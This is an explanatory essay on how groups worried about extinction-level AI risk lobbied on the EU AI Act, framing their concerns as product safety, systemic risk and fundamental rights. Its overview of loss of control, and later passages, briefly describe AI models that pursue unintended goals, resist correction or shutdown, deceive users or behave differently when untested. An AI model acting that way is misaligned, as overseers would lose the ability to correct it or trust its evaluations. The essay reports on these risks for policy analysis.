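# How Catastrophic AI Risk Was Put into the Language of EU Law

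## What EU law could say about AI risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the companies behind the most capable AI models for breaking the Act's rules. Among other dangers, those companies have to assess the risk that people lose control of a model. Some of the groups that pressed for such rules feared that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. In Brussels, most of them argued instead about systemic risk, product safety, consumer protection and fundamental rights, all terms already used in EU law.

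They feared what is usually called existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers very large harm, such as mass deaths, whether or not humanity survives.

Arguments about AI and extinction mostly describe two routes. One is misuse, in which a person, group or government uses AI to do harm it could not have done unaided. The standard example is designing a pathogen deadlier than any natural one. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. On this account, a very capable model comes out of training with goals its developers did not intend, works around attempts to correct it, and ends up with power that people cannot take back. This could happen even if nobody intended harm. Experts disagree widely about how likely either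 outcome is.

Misuse and loss of control raise quite different legal questions. When someone misuses a tool, the question is how much the company that built it should have done to stop that person. With loss of control, the developer may be the only culprit, and the trouble could start before anyone outside the company has bought or used anything.

### How the EU makes a law, and on what authority

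*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025) describes the process that most EU laws follow. The Commission drafts a proposal. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then separately develop their positions on it. Finally, negotiators from all three institutions settle the text in a closed negotiation called a trilogue.

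That text consists of binding articles, often annexes, and many introductory paragraphs called recitals. A recital creates no duty of its own, but the EU's Court of Justice interprets the articles in light of the law's purpose, which legislators declare in the recitals. A lobby group that cannot get a phrase into an article may therefore still want it in a recital.

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power to do so by treaty, so each law must rest on a particular treaty article, called its legal basis. No treaty article mentions AI. Marušić points out in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that the member states did not foresee AI when they last amended the treaties in 2009, and that EU legislators have regulated it through the internal market, the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states.

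The legal basis they used is Article 114 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020). It allows Parliament and the Council to bring national laws closer together in order to establish the internal market or make it work. Under its third paragraph, proposals concerning health, safety, environmental protection and consumer protection must start from a high level of protection. The article contains no reference to fundamental rights or to anything resembling the survival of humanity.

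The Court of Justice has limited the use of Article 114. In 2000, in a case that Germany brought, it annulled an EU ban on most tobacco advertising. As Marušić summarises the judgment, legislators may use the article against future obstacles to trade, provided those obstacles are likely and the law is designed to prevent them. They may not use it where the real purpose is something else, such as public health, and the benefit to the market is incidental.

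The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) closely follow that test. Under Recital 1, the Act's purpose is to improve the functioning of the internal market while ensuring a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The obstacle to trade, described in Recital 3, is that some member states had begun to explore their own AI rules, and diverging rules could fragment the market. A second legal basis, Article 16 on personal data, supports only a few rules on police use of AI.

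A regulation whose declared purpose was to prevent human extinction would have fared worse under this test, at least if its drafters could show only a passing benefit to trade. But mass death is a matter of health and safety, and Article 114 does not forbid a recital that mentions extinction. The article has also been read broadly. Kaminski and Selbst compare the growth of the EU's market powers to that of the US federal government's power over interstate commerce, and critics speak of "competence creep". Article 114 explains why the Act had to put a market reason first, but it does not by itself explain why the advocates left the fear of extinction out of the text that followed.

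National security is a firmer boundary, because the EU's treaties leave it to the member states. Article 2(3) of the Act repeats this and also excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* traces the wording of that exclusion to the last stages of the trilogue. EU market law can address public security, which is a separate term, although the same article warns that the Act draws the line between the two poorly. In the United States, people worried about AI and biological weapons can ask the federal government to act on national security grounds. In practice, an advocate in Brussels who feared an AI-assisted pandemic had to present it as a hazard of a commercial product, or as a threat to public health and public security.

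### Four legal languages

The AI Act draws most on product safety law. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) found that much of the Commission's draft repeated the wording of a 2008 decision that serves as a template for EU rules on products such as toys and lifts. EU law sets essential safety requirements for lifts, for example, and before selling one the maker carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the lift meets them. For some products, an independent body does the checking. The maker then attaches the CE mark and can sell the product anywhere in the EU. National market surveillance authorities monitor products once they are on sale.

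This law protects people's health and safety. The main duty falls on the maker, and putting the product on sale triggers it, so it applies before anyone gets hurt.

The AI Act relies heavily on two concepts, placing on the market and intended purpose. Under Article 3, placing on the market means making an AI system or model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The company that develops the system or model and places it on the market under its own name is the provider, and has most of the duties. Intended purpose means the use for which the provider intends the system, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The same program would therefore fall into a strictly regulated class if it were sold for sorting job applications, but not if it were sold for sorting recipes.

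Both concepts suit a lift, which has one use and endangers no member of the public until somebody installs it. They suit a powerful AI model less well because it may have thousands of uses and, if the fear about loss of control is right, could be dangerous while still in the laboratory. At that stage, the Act largely exempts models used for research.

Systemic risk is a term best known from banking. When a large bank fails, it can cause the banks that lent to it to fail too. Depositors elsewhere may panic and withdraw their money, and the damage can reach people who never had an account at the failed bank. Regulators therefore make the largest and most closely connected banks hold more capital than others, to protect the financial system and the economy that depends on it. This requirement applies to a bank because of its size and connections, even if its products are honest.

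The AI Act defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model's capabilities make it a source of systemic risk, much as size does for a bank. Of the four languages, this is the closest to catastrophic risk, because it covers harm that spreads and does not require an identified victim. It is also much broader. Many systemic risks would kill nobody, and a company can discuss the subject at length without addressing the possibility that worried the advocates.

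Consumer protection law starts from the individual buyer and protects people's ability to decide for themselves what to buy. As Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers commercial practices that materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour, or are likely to. For example, it forbids a shop with no plans to close from putting up a "closing down" sign to make customers hurry to buy. The duty falls on the trader, who breaches it by using such a practice, whether or not any customer can prove a loss.

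Consumer law overlaps with product safety law. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) treats all EU consumer legislation as giving effect to Article 38 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on consumer protection, and includes the rules on medical devices, which are also product safety rules. For someone worried about extinction, the appeal of consumer law is fairly narrow, because a bad purchase does far less harm than a pandemic. But it is the branch of law most often used to deal with companies that influence people against their own interests, and some fears about advanced AI concern this kind of influence.

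Fundamental rights are the rights in the Charter, such as life, dignity, privacy and non-discrimination. In an ordinary case, an employer rejects an applicant because of her ethnic origin, and the law protects that particular person's equal standing. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they apply EU law. Separate EU directives on equal treatment, which each country turns into national law, extend the ban on discrimination to private employers. The unfair treatment triggers the law, and the applicant usually has to go to court afterwards.

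That order of events sets rights apart from product rules. A post on the IACL-AIDC Blog, *The EU AI Act*, contrasts rules that fix in advance what a maker must do, often in measurable terms, with rights such as privacy and free speech, whose content is worked out later by arguing over individual cases. Both can apply in the hiring example. If the employer used software to sort the applications, the software's maker will have duties under the AI Act before selling it, and the employer may later have to answer to the rejected applicant. She would have to rely on other laws for that because, as Kaminski and Selbst note, the Act gives individuals no right of redress.

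Article 114 also affects how the Act treats fundamental rights. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) observes that, apart from data protection, Charter rights enter the Act only as reasons of public interest that justify restricting free movement in the market. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if it does not account for the structural differences between them.

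The Charter's right to life covers mass death in principle. It is a weak tool against extinction, however, because the procedure for enforcing it begins with an injured person's complaint, and nobody would be left to make one. Advocates could still invoke the right as a reason to make rules in advance, but the duties themselves would have to come from another area of EU law.

### The Act's two halves

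The older half of the Act regulates AI systems by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts them into four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. Providers of these systems must go through a version of the procedure for lifts, with a conformity assessment and a CE mark. Chatbots and deepfakes fall under transparency rules, which mostly require that people know they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. The Act leaves nearly all other AI systems unregulated.

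A general-purpose AI model can competently do many distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Such a model has no obvious place in this scheme. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that the levels attach to purposes, and a general-purpose model is by definition not limited to one. The success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, made the problem hard to ignore while the Act was still being negotiated, and the legislators added a separate set of rules for these models.

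This newer half regulates the model, whatever its use. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and most of them have signed the 2025 Code of Practice, which sets out how to do so. The European Commission confirms in a question-and-answer document that the rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. This matters because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

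The AI Office, a department of the Commission, is the supervisor. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission prefers to begin with technical talks and keeps these powers for when they are not enough.

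When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed the large-scale harms that the rules for the most advanced models address. They include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of control. The list therefore covers both routes by which people fear AI could cause extinction, although the announcement does not mention extinction itself.

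The Act took five years to reach that stage. Gstrein and colleagues, europeansources.info and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give the main dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act, with no separate rules for general-purpose models |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
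| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI |
| 8–9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement after a 36-hour session |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans begin to apply |
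| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement begins, including the AI Office's power to fine those providers |

The high-risk rules are missing from the table because they do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, with a later date for AI built into regulated products. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law also based on Article 114, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators' main reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. As a result, the Commission can already enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which were not in its 2021 proposal, while the product safety rules at the centre of that proposal do not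 yet apply.

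## Who the advocates were and why they chose these terms

Few of the organisations that worked on the AI Act did so because they feared extreme harm, and those that did were small. The best known is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded in 2014 to combat existential risks. In late 2022, Politico reported on its lobbying in Brussels. A NEWS.am summary of that article lists FLI's backers as Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin.

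FLI came to Brussels just after the Commission published its draft. Its first two EU employees were Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, and Risto Uuk, a policy researcher who had earlier done research for the Commission on trustworthy AI. In January 2022, they said in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on an effective altruism forum, that their Brussels work had started the previous May and that they were hiring a third person. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and many of its members rank preventing human extinction among the best uses of either. FLI had also recently announced a €20 million grant programme to reduce existential risk.

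The groups FLI funded included The Future Society, a non-profit headquartered in Boston. It joined the EU's lobbying register in September 2018, more than two years before the Commission proposed the Act. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), based on that register, shows a budget of just under €2 million for 2023. DALHAP Investments gave €750,000, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave €377,000, and FLI gave €365,000, about 18% of the budget. Four people spent part of their time on EU AI policy, equivalent to two full-time posts. The group had five recorded meetings about the Act with commissioners' advisers between October 2023 and June 2024, which is good access for a team of that size.

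Pour Demain is a Swiss think tank, according to *David Marti*, RegHorizon's profile of its AI programme manager. It had a different kind of access through its EU policy lead, who had previously worked on the Act in the secretariat of Parliament's internal market and consumer protection committee, according to his OECD profile, *Jimmy Farrell*.

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) started in Paris in March 2024, the month Parliament approved the Act, so it worked on the Code of Practice rather than the Act. Its founding announcement, *Announcing CeSIA*, lists eight employees, three freelancers and several funders, including Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Commission's Erasmus+ programme paid for some of the training camps that CeSIA's founders had created.

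A much larger set of organisations lobbied on the Act for other reasons. In November 2021, 115 of them called for a law that put fundamental rights first, as epicenter.works announced in *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). AlgorithmWatch and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, helped draft the statement, and FLI backed it. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to focusing solely on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

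### The wording of their papers

On the forum, Brakel and Uuk listed FLI's two priorities in Europe: to regulate autonomous weapons and to "mitigate the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" (brackets in the original). The *About us* page on FLI's website for people following the Act also lists two priorities. The one on weapons is the same, but the other is now to "promote the beneficial development of artificial intelligence".

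FLI may have changed its wording over time rather than using one message for its friends and another for Brussels, since Brakel's job title shows that the web page is the later of the two texts. The page also does little to hide FLI's concern with existential risk. It opens with FLI's work on "large-scale, extreme risks" and links to a Twitter account named FLIxrisk, after the usual abbreviation of existential risk.

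The position papers that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote for legislators are a better test. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* came out in May 2022, while Parliament and the Council were still working out their positions. The second paper, by Brakel and Uuk, came out in July 2023, for the trilogue. The counts below show how often some key terms appear in each paper, excluding footnotes.

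| Term | May 2022 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "existential", "extinction" or "catastrophic" | 0 | 0 |
| "systemic" | 0 | 4 |
| "democracy" | 0 | 4 |
| "fundamental rights" | 2 | 2 |
| "SME" (small or medium-sized enterprise) | 3 | 7 |

In the 2022 paper, FLI begins its case for regulation with an economic argument borrowed from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI. The argument is that if the Act left out general-purpose systems, the small firms building on them would have to make them comply, which might be impossible. FLI then lists dangers, all of which had already appeared, including leaks of personal data, anti-Muslim bias, and a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3 model that told someone to commit suicide.

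Brakel and Uuk express more alarm in the 2023 paper. They mention warnings from pioneers of the field, cheap chemical, biological and cyber weapons, and "technical alignment failures", in which a model does harm that nobody intended. They want the law to cover systems that can act in the world and plan further ahead. These points usually appear in arguments that AI could cause human extinction, but Brakel and Uuk don't draw that conclusion. They come closest in the footnotes. The footnote to their request that auditors check for "systemic risks to society as a whole" cites a taxonomy of "societal-scale risks" by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. Two others cite a paper called *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. A legislator's assistant could have found out what worried FLI by following up the references, but the recommendations themselves are mostly about audits, loopholes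 and small businesses.

Between the two papers, in March 2023, FLI published a much less restrained open letter. As SpaceWar recounts, it called on all AI laboratories to pause training of their most advanced systems for at least six months because of urgent risks to society. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk. Four months later, Brakel and Uuk asked the EU's negotiators for independent assessments before a system goes on sale, "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out, and an AI Office, but not for a pause. They also presented strict rules as good for business, citing commercial aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while traffic grew by 5% a year.

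The task explains part of this difference. The Act would not apply for about another two years, so it could not be used to impose a six-month pause, and the negotiators needed wording they could put into articles. But FLI did not give extinction as its reason for wanting those articles, though it could have.

The Future Society was even more restrained. In January 2024, its *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024) urged governments and Parliament to approve the final text. It put "European values and fundamental rights" first and mentioned systemic risks once, when describing the rules for the most capable models.

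FLI's staff were more direct outside legislative papers. In an interview with The Creative Process, Uuk listed existential risk and extinction among the outcomes FLI hopes to avoid.

In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Lisa Sophie Fenner of the University of Amsterdam systematically analysed policy and campaign documents from civil society organisations in Brussels. She found that traditional digital rights groups treated fundamental rights as the most pressing issue, while newer groups that specialised in AI advocated measures against existential risk. She attributes this split to institutional, organisational and financial factors. In July 2026 she presented a version under the same title that concentrates on two very active organisations and describes the newer groups as US-based and concerned with "existential and systemic risks" (Fenner, 2026). Only the abstracts are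 public, because the conference organiser reserves the full papers for participants. The abstracts do not name the groups, list the documents or explain how each factor worked.

Even so, if she found references to existential risk by reading these groups' documents systematically, the groups cannot have hidden their fear of extinction very well. She may have found the references mainly in campaign material such as open letters, or she may have counted phrases like "unpredictable risks". Either way, the claim of concealment has to be narrower. FLI left extinction out of the papers in which it proposed legal text, but discussed it elsewhere.

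Funding from donors concerned with existential risk helps to explain why such groups existed and why they chose to work on the most capable systems, but it cannot explain why they avoided the word "existential". FLI's grant programme existed to reduce existential risk, and FLI was one of The Future Society's larger donors. A group that wanted to please these donors would have used the word more.

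### Why they wrote this way

On the forum, Brakel and Uuk explained why they worked on the Act. It was the first AI law from any major regulator, and they thought it could set the direction for regulators elsewhere and so affect how the world deals with more powerful AI. Nobody asked them why they chose these terms, so their reasons mostly have to be inferred. Several are plausible, and more than one may be true.

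EU law limited whom Brakel and Uuk lobbied much more than it limited the terms they could use. Because the EU has little influence over security, they took their campaign on autonomous weapons to national capitals and worked on the AI Act in Brussels, and they gave this reason openly. But their 2023 paper still mentions national security, global security and biological weapons, and Article 114 would have allowed a recital on extinction too.

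Timing explains more of the choice of terms. By the time FLI arrived, the Commission's draft was already built around conformity assessments, CE marks and intended purposes, and an outsider could only try to amend it. Commission drafts are also hard to change. A participant in the forum session cited a 2019 study by Rauh of 2,200 Commission proposals, which suggests that a proposal from DG Connect, the department behind the Act, has a 40–55% chance of becoming law as originally written.

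FLI therefore attached its requests to articles that already existed. In March 2022 Tegmark, whose organisation exists to prevent the end of humanity, told a parliamentary hearing how to make the Act more "future proof". According to *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), his main suggestion was to make general-purpose systems comply with Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Two months later FLI published full draft articles, numbered to match a change that the French presidency of the Council was considering. France had by then proposed bringing general-purpose systems into the Act. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) notes that FLI had wanted this since the Commission's first draft.

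This explanation fits The Future Society less well. It had been lobbying in Brussels since 2018, so it could have argued for a different kind of law before the Commission settled on one. But its entry in the register suggests that it made advanced AI its main subject only in 2023.

Lawmakers and their advisers also rewarded careful drafting. Kai Zenner, who advised the centre-right MEP Axel Voss on the Act, told Politico that the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) staff were "rather pragmatic" and had legal and technical expertise. He added, as quoted by NEWS.am, that they were "sometimes a bit too worried about technology" but raised many good points. According to FLI's 2022 paper, Voss had suggested a version of one of its recommendations in a draft opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee. By late 2022, FLI's team of three had won arguments against Google and Microsoft.

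This kind of success gave FLI a reason to continue in the same style, but Zenner's praise cannot explain how the style began, because it came some months after the May 2022 paper, which was already written that way. Some earlier evidence suggests that FLI chose the style on purpose. In January 2022 Brakel and Uuk complained that too little policy research considered the longer term while also being "very practical", and they evidently hoped to produce some themselves.

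CeSIA's staff are the most explicit about persuasion. In *Announcing CeSIA*, they write that they present AI risks by showing failures that have already been demonstrated, and avoid "theoretical stuff like the orthogonality thesis", the claim that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal. The announcement also refers to "potentially catastrophic risks", so they were choosing their examples to suit an audience.

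Politico's article raised a less flattering possibility, that FLI's connections made it risky for the group to mention its main concern. Musk had just bought Twitter and was laying off many of its staff, which had drawn regulators' attention. Lawmakers might have become nervous about meeting a group he had funded. FLI also had links to effective altruism, which NEWS.am, summarising Politico, calls "a controversial ideology popular among tech billionaires". Some people worried that the group would distract lawmakers from more pressing problems.

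Talk of extinction did irritate people in Brussels. In January 2024 the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank there, published *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress*, which likens that fear to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. (Longtermism is the view that decisions made now should give heavy weight to the interests of people in the far future.) Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, later complained that ChatGPT's arrival had created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios". Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports Mazzini's remarks and mentions FLI's letter as part of the same mood.

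This explanation fits poorly with the order of events, because the complaints date from late 2022 or later and FLI was already writing in product terms by May 2022. Earlier that year, Brakel and Uuk had reported that many people in Brussels knew nothing of long-term AI risks but were generally receptive. FLI also published the pause letter with Musk's signature within months of Politico's article, which suggests that it did not fear the association with him. Embarrassment may have encouraged FLI to keep its legislative papers dry, but it is unlikely to be why FLI first wrote them that way.

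Any drawback to speaking openly about catastrophic AI risk has since lessened. In an October 2026 interview with Jahangir, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Uuk said that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had discussed loss of control on Finnish television.

The remaining explanation is that Brakel and Uuk meant what they wrote, and saw present failures and future catastrophe as one problem. Brakel told Politico that planes had already crashed because pilots could not overrule an autopilot, and that such failures might do more harm as the systems became more powerful. But he was talking to a journalist and had good reason to sound moderate.

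Brakel and Uuk's writing on the forum is better evidence of their thinking, because many readers there already took extinction seriously and did not need to hear about other harms. They still told those readers that work on near-term and future safety "can go hand in hand". They argued that people who worry about bias and discrimination should also worry about general-purpose systems, which could make both problems worse. FLI's support for the EDRi statement, which had appeared two months earlier, is consistent with this. Brakel and Uuk were recruiting on a public forum, so they may not have been fully candid. But this is the closest thing to a first-hand account of their thinking from that period, and it does not seem written to hide their motives.

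The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reasoned the same way in its 2022 paper. It called a general-purpose system "a single failure mode" because a flaw in it can pass into every product that other companies build on it. A prejudice against Muslims, for example, may spread to hundreds of products. Someone who fears loss of control can make the same argument about a model with dangerous goals, and would ask for the same remedy, which is to make the original developer test the model before anyone else builds on it. FLI could therefore write honestly about bias and still get part of what it wanted for other reasons.

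The Future of Life Institute (FLI) later took the same approach to deception by AI models, which is central to most accounts of how humans might lose control of AI. When some policymakers wanted to exempt foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, FLI's *Protect the EU AI Act* objected that "No other product can autonomously deceive users." FLI was presenting deception as a product defect that customers should worry about.

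The two concerns overlap only partly. A test for bias will not show whether a model behaves differently when it is not being tested, and a legislator who had heard only about bias would have had no particular reason to require one that would.

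## General-purpose AI as a product without a fixed purpose

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended purpose, so it hardly covered the models that worried the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Until mid-2023, FLI's main request on the Act was that it cover these models.

EU product law normally sorts products by purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce the ground. A manufacturer follows one European standard when selling the fabric for roads and another for dams. This causes little difficulty because the manufacturer knows its intended buyers and can make the fabric to suit them.

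The developer of a large language model trains it first and finds out afterwards what people do with it. Suppose such a developer has three customers. A hospital builds a tool on the model that reads patients' records and suggests diagnoses, a bank uses it to judge who can repay a loan, and a game studio uses it to write lines for its characters. The Commission's draft would have dealt with them roughly as follows:

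1. The developer describes the model as a tool for producing text. That is not a high-risk use, so the developer has none of the duties of a high-risk provider.
2. The bank's system is high-risk, because judging creditworthiness is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The hospital's is high-risk too, because software that suggests diagnoses is a medical device. The studio's is not.
3. Having adapted the model to high-risk uses, the bank and the hospital are responsible for compliance. They must manage risks from the design stage onwards, show that the training data suit the people concerned, and write the technical documentation.
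4. They cannot do most of this. The developer designed the model before they bought it and has not shown them the training data.
5. The studio has no high-risk duties, and nobody has had to examine the model itself.

Boine and Rolnick thought customers in the bank's position would either ignore the law, keep such models away from sensitive work, or retrain the model themselves and press the developer for its data. Most users of high-risk systems were local public bodies such as schools and emergency services, which were unlikely to have the money or staff to retrain a model.

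For someone worried about catastrophe, the game studio is the troubling customer because its copy of the model gets the least scrutiny in this example. If the model can explain how to make a nerve agent, it can do so whoever has licensed it. Boine and Rolnick mention a real case in which researchers took an open-source drug-discovery model and made it look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons. The model's intended purpose was medical, and the danger did not come from biased or unreliable data.

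The Council first responded by writing the gap into the law. In November 2021, Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a compromise text. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the compromise text's new recital, under which general-purpose AI systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Selling such a system would therefore trigger none of the Act's duties. A company that put one to a high-risk use would become its provider, as the bank does above.

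This made sense given how the Act worked, but it was the opposite of what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted. Its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) had come out three months earlier, in August.

### FLI's four articles

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian text in May. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), France deleted the exclusion and added Articles 4a to 4c. These covered general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their providers some of the duties for high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute published its own versions of the three articles that month, along with a definition for Article 3.

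For Article 3, FLI defined a general-purpose AI system as one "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as translation or image recognition, with "multiple intended and unintended purposes". Because the definition depended on what the system could do, it would have covered uses that the developer had never thought of. FLI wanted the Act to apply to such systems by default, arguing that software moves into new fields much faster than the EU can pass new laws.

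Article 4a would require providers to meet Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". They would also have to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, give users safety information, check regularly for new risks, and register the system in an EU database.

Under Article 4b, a system would undergo a conformity assessment before it went on sale. The assessment would involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to check products. The provider would then attach the CE mark.

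**Article 4c.** A company that adapted a general-purpose system could also become a provider. FLI wanted the law to be able to hold both the original developer and the adapting company responsible. It noted that the original developers were almost all large American or Chinese companies and were best placed to do the testing.

The duty to assess misuse did the most to address FLI's underlying concern. FLI justified it by pointing out that product safety law already used the idea of reasonably foreseeable use. A developer that took the duty seriously would have had to ask whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, although FLI's paper did not use that example. The duty to look for new risks would have covered abilities that appeared only after release.

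The Commission's draft contained less that addressed loss of control. The closest provision was Article 15, which required AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness "in the light of their intended purpose". FLI's use of the article was flawed because it applied this requirement to models with no single purpose, and the requirement made sense only for systems that had one.

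### What the Council and Parliament adopted

The Council of the EU's final position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), addressed that flaw. It treated a general-purpose system's possible use in high-risk systems as its "intended purpose". The developer of the model in the example would therefore have had to consider diagnosis and lending before it had any customers.

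However, the duties would not apply until the Commission adopted an implementing act, a more detailed piece of secondary law, to adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. It had up to 18 months after the Act entered into force to do so. The Council explained that this procedure would give member states the final say. Providers would check their own compliance, without the independent body that FLI had asked for.

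France had also included an exemption in May. The duties did not apply if a provider explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Boine and Rolnick expected providers to use this exemption, because the list of high-risk uses was short and specific. A developer could have excluded hospitals and banks in a paragraph of its terms of use and continued selling to other customers.

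The member states' ambassadors settled this text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. Parliament was slower, which gave it time to react to ChatGPT. It adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023).

Parliament wrote a new Article 28b for "foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The duties applied to the model itself. With the help of independent experts, a provider had to identify and reduce the risks that its model could foreseeably pose to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law. It also had to examine its training data for bias, limit energy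 use, write documentation, run a quality management system and register the model.

| | FLI, May 2022 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Systems able to do many tasks, intended or not | Systems intended for general functions that may have high-risk uses | Models trained on broad data and designed for generality |
| Where the duties appear | In the Act | In a later Commission act | In the Act |
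| Check before sale | Involves a notified body | By the provider | By the provider, with independent experts |
| Exemption by disclaimer | No | Yes | No |

Article 28b of Parliament's text also required providers to achieve appropriate levels of "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity". Corrigibility is a term from research on loss of control. A corrigible AI system does not resist when people try to correct it or shut it down. Parliament had thus made a central concern of people who fear extinction from AI a product requirement.

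The word was already in an earlier version, the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), which Parliament's negotiators were discussing in April. That version also defined "large training runs" as those needing computing power above a very high threshold, and required the AI Office to keep a record of them. It would have made developers collect the name, contact details and identity documents of every company that wanted to build on their models. A record of large training runs makes more sense if the size of a model is itself a reason for concern than if the worry is bias in hiring or lending.

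The draft does not identify who proposed these passages, so they are weak evidence of FLI's influence. Its recitals also give more ordinary reasons for the new rules. One uses "lack of control" to mean that companies building on a model have no say in how the developer made it, and treats this as a matter of fairness between businesses.

### The same request for different reasons

In April 2023 a group with other concerns made much the same request. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) urged the EU to regulate the original developers of general-purpose AI. Most of the group worked at the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute or the Mozilla Foundation, which are known for work on the harm that technology companies do now. Another member worked for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Mozilla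 Foundation counted 57 further signatories, some of them organisations.

Gebru and colleagues cited hate speech against minorities, narrow or biased views that a model picks up from its data, and models that reproduce people's phone numbers, addresses and medical documents, but did not mention extinction or loss of control. They argued that the harms they cited come with the model "regardless of how downstream actors retool" it, and that companies further down the chain can't repair them. In the example, neither the bank nor the hospital can remove a stranger's medical file from a model it did not train.

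They were particularly critical of the Council's exemption. A disclaimer deep in the technical documentation would let large developers easily escape responsibility, they wrote, and would leave smaller companies liable for decisions they had no part in. They compared the disclaimer to privacy notices, which rarely tell people much about what happens to their data.

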